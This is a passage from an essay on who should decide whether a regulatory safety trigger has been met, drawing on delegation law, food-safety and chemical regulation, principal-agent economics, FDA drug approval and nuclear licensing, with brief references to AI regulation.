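The Court left room for bodies that hold no executive power, citing an earlier case that distinguished investigating and informing from enforcing. Under *Bowsher*, however, making a finding that forces the President to act counts as carrying out the law. Together, the two rulings suggest that Congress can still protect a body that reports whether a trigger has been met, but probably not one whose finding obliges a company to act. Giving the decision to a cabinet member avoids this problem, which is one attraction of proposals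 to give the US commerce secretary power over frontier AI models. Congress can also restrain a President's appointees in other ways. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a supermajority on a commission, so that at least one minority-party member must agree, though this could slow or deadlock the commission.

Private deciders face a separate legal limit. US telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private non-profit company forecasts the fund's needs each quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the forecast to set the charge. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided in June 2025, challengers argued that this gave a private company the power to tax. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because the company was subordinate to the FCC, which kept the final decision. A private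 assessor can therefore do much of the work of determining whether a trigger has been met, but the Court's reasoning does not support letting its finding bind people without a public body's approval.

### Delegation in the European Union

European law reached a similar position much earlier. In the 1950s the European Coal and Steel Community let private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill. In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use a court can check against objective criteria. Delegating wide discretion was not allowed, because the delegate's choices would replace the institution's and responsibility would pass to the delegate.

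A 2014 case, C-270/12, showed how much judgement an agency can exercise under this "Meroni doctrine". An EU regulation allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority to restrict short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares hoping to buy them back at a lower price. The agency could act if it found a cross-border threat to financial stability, or to the orderly functioning of financial markets, that national regulators had not adequately addressed. Britain argued that *Meroni* forbade this kind of discretion.

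The Court disagreed. The agency had to weigh specified factors, consult the EU's body for systemic risk, and review any restriction at least every three months. The Court held that these conditions limited the agency's discretion enough for courts to review it, even though a "threat" to markets is much vaguer than a deficit of $110 billion. An unelected EU agency may therefore decide that a fairly open-ended trigger has been met, provided that the law sets enough criteria and procedures for the decision.

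### Setting the threshold and delegating the finding

Supporters of independent bodies reply that legislators can make the value judgement themselves by choosing the threshold, and leave the independent body to decide only whether it has been met. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, developed this idea in the 2018 book *Unelected Power*. Tucker would insulate an agency from day-to-day politics only under strict conditions. Legislators must be able to state a clear objective and monitor whether the agency meets it. The public's preferences must be fairly stable, and politicians must have real difficulty keeping their promises. The agency should not make major choices about values or about who gains and who loses. The law should also settle in advance who can do what in an emergency.

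The Comptroller General's task in 1985 fits much of this description. Congress chose the targets, protected the programmes it cared about most, and prescribed a formula for the cuts. But the threshold, though precise, still left room for judgement, as Corpus Christi's did. Legislators can reduce that room, for example by requiring the decider to average several forecasts, as the 1985 act did with those of two budget offices.

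When the threshold is vague, the agency has to set it as well as apply it. It cannot decide whether a dam's risk is "unacceptable" without choosing how much risk is acceptable. Its first decision will in effect set the rule for later ones, and legislators who dislike the result will need to pass a new law. By Tucker's own conditions for delegation, legislators should not have delegated the decision. But if a minister makes it instead, the problem of broken promises returns.

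Legislators could ask the agency to propose a precise threshold before anyone knows which dams will fail it, and then vote on the proposal. Elected officials would still make the value judgement, and it would bind them later. This approach works best for old technologies with long records of failure. For a new technology, people may not know enough to choose a sensible threshold, and legislators may prefer a vague word because they can't agree on a number.

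### Reasons, hearings and courts

Officials can also answer for their decisions without facing an election, by publishing their reasons, holding hearings for the people affected, and defending the decisions in court.

The deficit law shows that requiring an agency to explain its decision does less when no one can reject a poor explanation. OMB had to explain its differences with CBO, and newspapers printed both figures. For fiscal 1990, the Los Angeles Times' *Deficit as High as $141 Billion Projected* compared CBO's forecast of $141 billion with OMB's $127 billion. Readers could see the disagreement and its cause, but only OMB's forecast had legal effect.

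Courts can review an independent body's decision if the rule gives them something to check. The 1985 US deficit-control act barred judges from reviewing the Comptroller General's economic data, assumptions and methods, but the District Court thought a judge could still check whether the Comptroller General had used the assumptions that Congress required. If a law says only "unacceptable risk", a judge has no required assumptions to check. The judge can defer to the agency and mostly check whether it followed the right procedure and gave coherent reasons. Or the judge can decide what "unacceptable" means, which replaces one unelected official's judgment with another's. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court moved towards the second option by telling judges to interpret ambiguous laws for themselves instead of deferring to agencies.

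Hearings and lawsuits can also bias decisions towards finding that a trigger has not been met. A company that faces a costly shutdown has good reason to hire lawyers, attend the hearing and appeal. The people whom a missed trigger would harm may not know that they are at risk, and some may not yet be born. If the threshold is so vague that the decider could defend either answer, it is often safer for the decider to say that it has not been met, because nobody at the hearing will challenge that answer.

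## The case for letting the regulated firm decide and disclose

Neither an independent body nor an elected official runs the plant, which weakens both as judges of whether a trigger has been met. Supporters of self-determination with disclosure would leave the decision to the firm that runs it and require the firm to publish the decision and its reasons.

US food safety law leaves many such decisions to firms. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) issued rules requiring meat and poultry plants to use Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). As Coglianese and Lazer (2003) explain in *Management-Based Regulation*, each plant lists what could go wrong, picks the points in its process where it can control each hazard, and sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It then monitors those limits itself. If a reading falls outside a limit, the plant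 must find and fix the cause and keep the affected food off the market. The plant therefore sets the threshold, gathers the evidence, decides whether the threshold has been crossed, and acts on that decision.

One reason to let plant operators make these decisions is that plants differ too much for an outsider to know each one well. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote similar rules for fruit juice, it noted that no two processors used the same source of ingredients, the same technique or identical facilities. Conditions in a plant can also change suddenly, and the workers there see the change first. They can stop the line the same day, while an outside body has to hear about the problem, send someone and reach a decision. Testing the finished product can't replace their judgment, because perishable food sometimes has to leave the plant before the laboratory results arrive.

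Supporters also argue that a firm takes more care over a decision it is responsible for. Managers are more likely to see rules they wrote themselves as reasonable, and a firm that makes its own determination can't blame a bad one on a regulator's approval.

Coglianese and Crum (2025) make a similar argument about AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. General-purpose models have so many uses and change so quickly that regulators will struggle to specify in advance which designs or results are safe. The developer is better placed to keep looking for new risks.

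### How an outside decider loses its expertise

An independent body may start out with people who understand the industry as well as anyone in it, but supporters of letting the firm decide doubt that this can last. A public body often can't match what a successful firm pays specialists, so some of the body's experts leave. Those who stay no longer work on the newest systems, and their knowledge becomes outdated. They come to depend on data that the firm collects and explains to them.

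Food inspection shows how inspectors' knowledge can become outdated even when they are in the plant every day. USDA inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, a method called "poke and sniff", which can't detect microbes. Under HACCP, they had to oversee plans for controlling microbes. Coglianese and Lazer describe a 2002 report by congressional auditors, which found that inspectors could judge whether a plant was following its plan, but not whether the plan was adequate. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review all the plans. The FDA visited fish processors only once a year. About half the time, the product line it had chosen to inspect wasn't running, so the inspectors read the firm's records instead.

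*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) supplied the standard terms for this problem. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a principal, such as a company's board, has the right to choose a project. An agent, such as the company's management, investigates the options and recommends one. The principal can investigate too, and if she learns the facts, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she accepts the agent's recommendation, because choosing blindly could be much worse.

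Suppose a regulator formally decides every case but has a 20% chance of understanding a fault well enough to judge it, while the company has a 90% chance. The regulator's own judgement then settles 20% of cases. In another 72% (0.8 × 0.9), only the company understands the fault, so its view prevails. In the remaining 8%, neither understands it.

An agent gains more real authority when the principal has too many agents to oversee or must decide quickly. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the idea to managers who take advice from AI systems. It adds that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if a manager still signs off. A company that chooses which tests to run on a suspected fault has much the same advantage.

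An outside body that keeps formal authority can also have less information. An agent that expects the principal to overrule it has less reason to investigate and, if their interests are far apart, has reason to withhold what it already knows. In the basic version of the model, giving the agent the final decision eases both problems.

But Aghion and Tirole's model favours delegating decisions that matter little to the principal and on which she can trust the agent, not every decision the agent knows more about. They observe that companies usually keep control at headquarters when one division's decisions could seriously hurt the others. A decision to keep running a faulty chemical plant could hurt people outside the company.

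An uninformed regulator also doesn't have to take the company's word. A principal who knows that one of the options is harmful can refuse to approve anything until the agent produces verifiable evidence that rules it out. A law could similarly require a shutdown unless the company proves that the fault is absent. That would keep more real authority outside the company, but it would also cause more false alarms.

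### Accuracy against bias

A simple formula shows how much bias better information can make up for. Suppose a chemical company must shut down a reactor once corrosion has removed 20 mm of steel from its wall, and someone has to estimate how much steel has gone. The estimate will contain chance errors, and its variance measures how widely they scatter. It may also be too high or too low on average, which is its bias. If we score each estimate by the square of its error, so that being 4 mm out counts 16 times as much as being 1 mm out, the average score is

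expected loss = variance + bias².

An unbiased outside inspector loses only the variance of the inspector's own estimates. The company has a smaller variance because it knows the reactor better, but it also loses the square of its bias. It is the better decider when

company's bias² < inspector's variance − company's variance.

| Decider | Variance | Bias | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspector | 9 | None | 9 |
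| Company that keeps its estimate private | 1 | 4 mm too low | 1 + 16 = 17 |
| Company that must publish its estimate | 1 | 2 mm too low | 1 + 4 = 5 |

With these numbers, the inspector does better than a company that keeps its estimate private, but the company does better if having to publish halves its bias. The two do equally well when the company's bias is about 2.8 mm, the square root of 8.

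Under the same formula, if the inspector's knowledge becomes so outdated that the variance reaches 20, even the company that publishes nothing does better. If the inspector simply copies the company's private estimate, the inspector's loss is also 17, so independence does not reduce the loss.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reached a related conclusion about whether a decision-maker should delegate to a better-informed expert or only ask for advice. Asking for advice loses information, because the expert has reason to slant it and the decision-maker has reason to discount it. Dessein found that delegating is better if the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually made the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict was extreme. Some safety triggers do involve an extreme conflict. The company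 in the earlier example, which bore only 5 of the 50 in harm, preferred to keep running even when it was certain the fault was real.

Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty (2014), in *Communication and authority with a partially informed expert*, showed that delegating to an expert who is only partly informed may not be best, even if the expert and the party delegating want almost the same thing. The developer of a new technology may be in this position, knowing more about it than any outsider but still not very much.

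Another difficulty is that outsiders rarely know how biased a firm is. Rush, Smirnov and Wait, in *Communication breakdown*, found that it can then be better to keep the decision and ask for advice. If the reactor company's bias is equally likely to be 0 or 4 mm, it averages 2 mm, but the expected loss is 1 + (0 + 16)/2 = 9, no better than the inspector's. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) shows that a principal who knows only the largest possible bias can guard against the worst case by designing the rule for that bias. That result concerns how much discretion to give an agent rather than which agent to choose, but equally cautious lawmakers would assume a bias of 4 mm here and choose the inspector.

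Squared error also treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, when only an underestimate can cause a miss. Suppose corrosion has actually removed 21 mm, and chance errors follow a bell curve. The inspector would report less than 20 mm, and so miss the trigger, about 37% of the time. The company that must publish would miss it about 84% of the time, even though its expected loss is lower. At 25 mm the company would almost never miss, while the inspector would still miss about 5% of the time. So the company's better information helps most when the trigger has clearly been met, and its bias does the most harm in close cases. If everyone knew the bias was exactly 2 mm, lawmakers could cancel it by setting the threshold at 18 mm, though the company might respond by lowering its estimates further.

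An outside decider can also use the company's published estimate. If the inspector averages it with an independent estimate, the bias falls to 1 mm and the variance to 2.5, for an expected loss of 3.5, compared with the company's 5. Disclosure can therefore also strengthen the case for an outside decider, if the outsider still gathers some evidence of its own and the company doesn't start slanting its estimates more.

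### Why publishing might reduce bias

The case for letting firms decide whether a trigger has been met depends heavily on disclosure making them less biased. Economists have a theory of why it might. In a simple example, five food plants make products with contamination risks of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Each plant knows its own risk and can publish or withhold its test results, but can't fake them.

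1. If no plant publishes, buyers assume that each has the average risk of 3%. The plants at 1% and 2% are better than that, so they publish.
2. The plants that stay silent now have an average risk of 4%, so the 3% plant publishes too.
3. Silence now suggests a risk of 4.5%, so the 4% plant publishes.
4. Only the 5% plant is still silent, and buyers can work out why.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed, in a model of selling, that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. The economist Sanford Grossman published a similar result the same year. If readers are this sceptical, a firm that announces that a trigger has not been met but leaves out the test results invites them to assume that the tests went badly. The firm therefore has reason to publish the results, which would make a slanted determination harder to defend.

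The theory assumes that firms can stay silent but can't lie. Lying is risky if courts can punish false statements. Rivals who use similar technology may recognise an implausible result, and employees who have seen the evidence may contradict it, though they need protection to do so. Coglianese and Lazer cite a critic of HACCP who warned that without such protection, food companies had little reason not to falsify their records.

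Readers must also know that the firm has something to disclose. Another economist, Ronald Dye, showed in 1985 that managers can hide bad news when investors think the managers may have no news. Outsiders can't tell a company that has never tested for a fault from one that is hiding a bad result. The untested company can truthfully say that it has no results, which gives firms a reason not to test.

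Even a firm that tests may investigate the wrong things. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* finds that an expert who makes the final decision learns which option is best for themselves and then chooses it. A company might study the cost of a shutdown in much more detail than the danger to its neighbours.

Disclosure is only one way to reduce bias. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) lists others, including training, screening, internal controls and changes to an organisation's culture.

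### Requiring the firm to look

Governments can respond to wilful ignorance by requiring firms to study their own risks, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. A firm must identify its hazards and write a plan for controlling them, and usually must also follow the plan and keep records. Other rules specify what equipment a firm must use or what result it must achieve.

Letting the regulated firm decide may work best where firms differ widely and regulators can't easily measure the results. Chemical safety fits both conditions. After an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, US regulators adopted management-based rules that came to cover more than 25,000 facilities. No laboratory test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely, and serious accidents are too rare to be a regular measure of safety.

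Requiring firms to act on whatever they find can discourage them from looking. Suppose a safety study has a 10% chance of finding a change that would save a firm $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so the firm will pay for it if it costs less than that. Now suppose the study also has a 10% chance of finding a danger that the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million to fix. The firm now loses $100,000 on average, before the cost of the study itself, so it has a reason not to run the study. A trigger that depends on a firm's own tests creates the same incentive unless the law also requires the tests.

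Early results from food plants were mixed. Three years after the FDA's rules took effect, most fish processors still had plans that violated the rules. In 2000 and 2001 the USDA examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth, slightly less than 1% of those it inspected. It found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those, the plant had not fully analyzed its own hazards, though it was free to apply its special knowledge to the task.

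Yet food seems to have become safer. Salmonella was about 10% to 60% less common after HACCP began, depending on the type of meat. Illnesses from seven major foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These comparisons don't rule out other causes. Coglianese and Crum cite later research that linked HACCP to less foodborne illness and linked state laws on pollution planning to reductions in toxic air pollution.

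One of those state laws, in Massachusetts, requires firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Massachusetts reported an 87% fall in toxic emissions between 1990 and 1999, though many other New England states without comparable laws also beat the national average. A firm that has found a cheap way to cut pollution may need little further pressure. The evidence is less encouraging for triggers that require expensive action, because a firm can drop the projects that would cost it money.

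These programmes also provide better evidence on planning and record-keeping than on public disclosure, because HACCP records go to inspectors and Massachusetts lets firms keep their plans secret.

Coglianese and Crum would require AI developers to identify possible harms, test for them, document the results and keep monitoring a system after release. Regulators could inspect the records, and outside auditors could review the plans. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona at night. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not classify her correctly. The company knew its own system best, but Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of its safety plan might have prompted more testing at night.

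### Where disclosure falls short

The buyers in Milgrom's model can punish a silent seller by paying less. People who live next to a chemical plant may buy nothing from it, so the company loses little if they assume the worst. Even customers may have no way to respond. Food poisoning is hard to trace to a particular processing plant, so the risk of a lawsuit or a damaged reputation gives plants less reason to be careful.

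Many readers can't check what a firm publishes. They may not know which tests the firm should have run, or they may need access to the system to repeat them. For AI models, the developer usually controls that access. Coglianese and Crum report doubts about whether the documents AI companies publish about their models tell readers enough to judge how responsibly those companies manage risk. They also leave open whether test results should go to the public or only to regulators.

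Firms have legitimate reasons to redact part of a published decision, which may contain trade secrets or details that would help someone attack the system. But if an innocent firm might withhold a test result, readers can less confidently infer that a withheld result is bad, and a firm hiding a bad result can give the same reasons. A regulator could read the full version in confidence, but would then need the expertise that supporters of self-determination expect it to lose.

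Liability can also discourage a firm from recording a problem, because managers may prefer not to commission an internal report that could become evidence against the company. Environmental regulators have tried to reassure firms that internal audits will generally not be used against them, which encourages honest records but makes those records less useful for enforcement. Hazards that only a firm's own experts could find are often the easiest for it to hide. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies may leave such hazards out of their plans, especially when fixing them would be expensive.

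Finally, publication lets others correct a bad determination only after the firm has made it. Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, in which an agent can act without prior approval but the principal can step in later, at a cost. A regulator with that power could let a firm decide, read its published reasons, and reverse the decision if it was seriously wrong. This could work well for a slow leak that harms people only after years of exposure. It would do much less for people who had already eaten contaminated meat, or for the passengers on the two Boeing 737 MAX flights that crashed before regulators grounded the plane worldwide.

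## Are independent bodies too cautious?

A company deciding whether to shut its own plant has a reason to find that the trigger has not been met. An independent body doesn't pay for the shutdown, but it may be too cautious, because journalists can name the victims of a real danger it misses and the official who failed them. People harmed by a false alarm, or by a decision that took three years when one was enough, may never find out.

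Drug approval has produced the most evidence on whether independent bodies are too cautious. The FDA must keep a new drug off the US market unless the company shows that the drug is safe and effective. A miss lets through a drug that is harmful or useless, and a false alarm keeps out or delays one that works. People who die of a side effect can be identified, and their families may sue, but people who die for want of an unapproved drug are hard to tell apart from others who die of the disease.

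In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, told senators that Congress had held so many hearings criticising drug approvals that the agency had not tried to count them. He said the agency could not find one in its history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug. Seidman (1977) argued in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that members of Congress favour victims they can see, because they can put a grieving family in front of the cameras.

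### How blame moves the cut-off

As before, a decider should act when the probability that the trigger has been met exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss. If *F* is 1 and *M* is 9, the cut-off is 10%. But if the body fears blame for a miss so much that it treats *M* as 99, it will act whenever the probability exceeds 1%.

The harm occurs in cases between the two cut-offs. At a probability of 5%, the body acts even though society's average loss is 0.95 from acting and 0.45 from waiting. In the most doubtful cases where it acts, the body accepts 99 false alarms to catch one real danger, while society would accept only nine.

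The formula also applies when false alarms bring the louder complaints. If the body weighs each one as 81 instead of 1, it will wait until it is 90% sure that the trigger has been met.

### Was the FDA too cautious?

The modern rules followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in many countries. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept the drug off the US market because the company had not tested it adequately. Even so, about 20,000 Americans took it as an "experimental" drug, and ten women among them had babies with deformities. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA control over human trials.

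Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure whether the 1962 law's benefits exceeded its costs. If doctors had been wasting money on useless drugs, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned that the drugs didn't work. Peltzman compared demand soon after a drug's launch with demand four years later and found little difference, even before 1962. The law therefore had little waste to prevent, perhaps $100 million a year. But the number of new chemical compounds reaching the market fell from about 42 a year in 1951–1962 to 16 in 1963–1970. Peltzman put the cost of fewer drugs and less information at $300–400 million a year, and the cost of weaker competition at another $50 million. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

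The FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman had allowed for the earlier decline, and answered that the FDA's idea of an important drug was subjective. A more damaging objection is that his method depends on doctors noticing when a drug doesn't work. Doctors relied heavily on what manufacturers told them, so steady sales might show only that they hadn't learned a drug was ineffective. Other economists, including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins in a 1975 comment, also disputed the analysis. An economist on the staff of a federal review panel later concluded that the evidence didn't support a firm judgement of the law's overall effect.

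The pharmacologist William Wardell found stronger evidence of excessive caution by comparing drugs one by one in the United States and Britain. Britain had introduced more new drugs between 1962 and 1971, and Wardell judged that its patients had gained more from them than they lost through side effects. The FDA had told the Senate in 1973 that Americans were missing nothing of value, but a year later the head of its drugs bureau withdrew that claim. Seidman found that the agency had approved no new heart drugs from 1968 to 1972. Staff blamed one reviewer, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were enough drugs already.

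But practolol, one of the heart drugs that critics said Americans were missing, turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. The FDA was probably too cautious about heart drugs around 1970, but its caution probably did less harm than the list of missing drugs implied. Critics make much larger claims about drugs that nobody ever developed. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who blame the 1962 law for six decades of lost lives. Nobody can list the drugs in question, so the claim is hard to prove or refute.

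### The error rate that does least harm

A drug that doesn't work can pass its trial by luck. The usual statistical standard limits the chance of this to 2.5%, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what the limit should be if the only aim were to minimise harm to patients.

Montazerhodjat and Lo's 2015 working paper of the same title sets out the method for 25 of the deadliest diseases. It scores the severity of each disease from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), using US data on deaths and disability. In the model, the harm to each patient from refusing a drug that works equals the severity of the disease. The harm from approving one that doesn't work is 0.07 per patient, the average severity of harm from medical treatment. The model also counts harm during the trial, both to people taking a useless drug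 and to everyone waiting for a good one.

The cut-off formula gives a rough idea of the results. For pancreatic cancer, the harm from a false alarm is 0.71 and the harm from a miss is 0.07, so the FDA should refuse a drug only if it is more than 91% likely to be useless. For prostate cancer, the harm from a false alarm is 0.05, so the FDA should refuse a drug if it is more than about 42% likely to be useless.

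| Disease | Severity | Chance of passing a useless drug that minimises harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The 2.5% standard was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five. The 2019 version gives similar ranges, 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. On this evidence, the standard's main fault is that it doesn't vary with how ill the patients are.

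The exact figures depend on generous assumptions. In the model, every drug enters its trial with an even chance of working. If only one in ten pancreatic cancer drugs worked, the best limit for a trial of the same size would be between 8% and 9%, still well above 2.5%. The model also assumes that useless drugs do the same harm whatever the disease, and it leaves out what patients and insurers would spend on them. The 2.5% standard doesn't fully describe how the FDA behaves either, since the agency has faster routes for serious diseases and sometimes accepts indirect evidence of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour.

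### Approvals that came too easily

Other research suggests that the FDA can also be too lenient. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. For 32% of them, the agency later issued a serious new warning or safety announcement, or the drug left the market for safety reasons. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* looked at 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval, a faster route to market, between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, usually by adding a warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

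A later warning doesn't prove the approval was a mistake. Trials are too small to reveal rare side effects, and most of these drugs stayed on sale because their benefits still outweighed their risks.

Deadlines give a better test of whether pressure changes decisions. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to target dates for its reviews. Average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems than other drugs. Their odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, but so few drugs did that the true figure could have been anywhere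 from 1.3 to 28.

The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the numbers. An FDA official also pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found errors in the data behind a 2012 follow-up and said the follow-up had ignored obvious alternative explanations. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of the FDA's most serious warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law.

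However, Downing and colleagues found something similar to the 2008 result in a later group of drugs. Drugs approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety events. Those the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, so speed alone doesn't seem to be the problem. Reviewers may rush their doubtful cases as the deadline approaches, or doubtful drugs may take longer to review and also cause more trouble later. The studies don't show which explanation is right, but they make it hard to argue that blame for misses always outweighs the other pressures on reviewers.

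### When the industry does the complaining

Fear of blame can even make a regulator lenient. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, Leaver (2009) studied the state commissions that set US electricity prices. When a utility's costs fall, the commission should open a review and cut the utility's prices. If it does this by mistake, the utility "squawks", complaining publicly that the regulator got it wrong. If the commission wrongly leaves prices alone, the utility keeps quiet, and households rarely notice that they are overpaying.

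In Leaver's model, regulators want to do a good job, but also want other people to think they are able. Suppose that half of them are able and judge costs correctly 90% of the time, while the rest manage 60%. If everyone follows their own judgement, onlookers will draw these conclusions:

- After a review that proves justified, they put the chance that the regulator is able at 60%.
- After a review that proves mistaken, they put it at 20%.
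- If the regulator leaves prices alone, they learn nothing and stay at 50%.

An able regulator who opens a review can expect an average of 56%, so opening one is worth the risk, while a weaker regulator can expect 44% and does better by leaving prices alone. But weak regulators can't all leave prices alone every time, because onlookers would then take any review as proof of ability. As a result, weak regulators open only some of the reviews they should.

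Leaver tested the model on 99 electric utilities in 39 states between 1982 and 1990. A regulator with a short term will soon need another job and should worry more about reputation, so short terms should mean fewer reviews. Under the theory of capture, long terms should mean fewer reviews, because they give a regulator and a company time to build a corrupt relationship. Having a six-year term rather than a five-year one raised the chance of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average. The effect was about 12 points where costs had fallen most and zero where they had risen most, as the model predicts.

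When states shortened regulators' terms, reviews dropped straight away, before the sitting commissioners could have lost any experience. This suggests that greater experience isn't the only reason regulators with longer terms open more reviews. Electricity prices were also lower where terms were longer. Leaver estimated that an extra year of term saved each household about $20 per year. That assumes each home used about 31,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly three times the real average, so $6 or $7 is more likely.

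### Nuclear licensing

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may license a US reactor only if it has reasonable assurance that the reactor will adequately protect the public. If it wrongly approves a reactor that then has an accident, people will know when and where it happened, and the victims will live nearby. Wrongly refusing or delaying a reactor may keep a coal or gas plant running longer, and the air pollution would then kill people who can't be identified. When Congress created the NRC in 1974, it gave the job of promoting nuclear power to a different agency, so weighing these pollution deaths was not the commission's task.

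Critics of slow licensing at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) point to NuScale, an American company that applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016 and received full certification in January 2023. The company says it spent more than $500 million preparing its application. But slow licensing can't explain most of the decline in reactor building. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, and utilities finished only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Licensing those two took about four years, and building them took more than eleven. Safety rules can also raise the cost of construction, so licensing time doesn't measure their full effect. Some delays are the applicant's fault. In 2022 the NRC rejected an application from another reactor company, Oklo, because Oklo had not supplied enough safety information.

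By 2024 complaints about delay had grown, as both parties wanted more low-carbon electricity and technology companies wanted power for data centres. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed that July, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. In effect, Congress was telling the commission to take account of the harm done by needless caution. The Act also cut fees for advanced reactors and set a 25-month limit for decisions on certain new reactors at existing nuclear sites.

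President Trump went further in a May 2025 executive order, accusing the NRC of guarding against remote risks without regard to the cost. The order called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months and a cap on the hourly fees the NRC could charge, so that delay would cost the agency money. It also directed the NRC to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer, and to rewrite its rules within 18 months. A companion order had the Department of Energy approve some test reactors itself.

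In June 2025 Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said the President had given no cause. The Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* a year later probably lets a president dismiss any of the commissioners without cause. Reviews have become faster. In December 2025 the NRC finished its safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, after about 18 months and well ahead of the original schedule. The commission then granted a construction permit.

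This shows that the NRC can work faster, but not whether it now makes more mistakes, which may take decades to appear. The ADVANCE Act changed what the commission should weigh and left its members in place. The dismissal gave commissioners a personal reason to fear delay, but no similar reason to fear missing a danger, since that might come to light long after they have left. The commission could therefore go from being too cautious to not being cautious enough.

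### Which error people can see

An independent body tends to avoid the kind of error that people will notice and complain about. For the FDA of the early 1970s, that error was approving a harmful drug, and for Leaver's commissions it was holding an unjustified review. A body that doesn't bear the losses from acting isn't necessarily too cautious, and some regulators have been lax before disasters.

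An agency can become less cautious when different people start to complain. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. People dying for lack of treatment had become visible, and the agency created quicker routes to approval over the next few years. In 2020, the harm from waiting for a Covid vaccine was visible worldwide. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that accelerated approval of the vaccines brought unprecedented net benefits. But a visible group of patients can also push an agency too far. In 2021, after patient groups had campaigned for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, the FDA approved it against the advice of its outside experts. The manufacturer abandoned the drug less than three years later.

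An independent body's failure to catch a harm can go unnoticed. Seidman noted that a country will spend almost without limit to rescue a trapped miner, but comparatively little on making mines safer, because nobody knows whose lives the safety measures will save. A body that watches for slow harms, such as a chemical that causes a few extra cancers in a large population, may get little blame for missing one and a great deal from the people whose factory it closes. We should expect such a body to be too lenient, however independent it is. The body's own terms can also create incentives, as when licence rules reward an AI assessor for raising concerns.

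### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to make the body publish an estimate of both errors. With each refusal, a drug regulator could estimate how many patients would benefit if the drug worked, how likely it was to work, and how many people it might harm. Critics could then see when the regulator was treating a miss as 99 instead of 9. But these estimates take time, and a regulator can slant them to justify what it already wanted to do. They also can't cover drugs that companies never tried to develop. Leaver suggests independent audits that publicise good decisions as well as bad ones. To be useful, the audits would have to sample decisions that nobody complained about.

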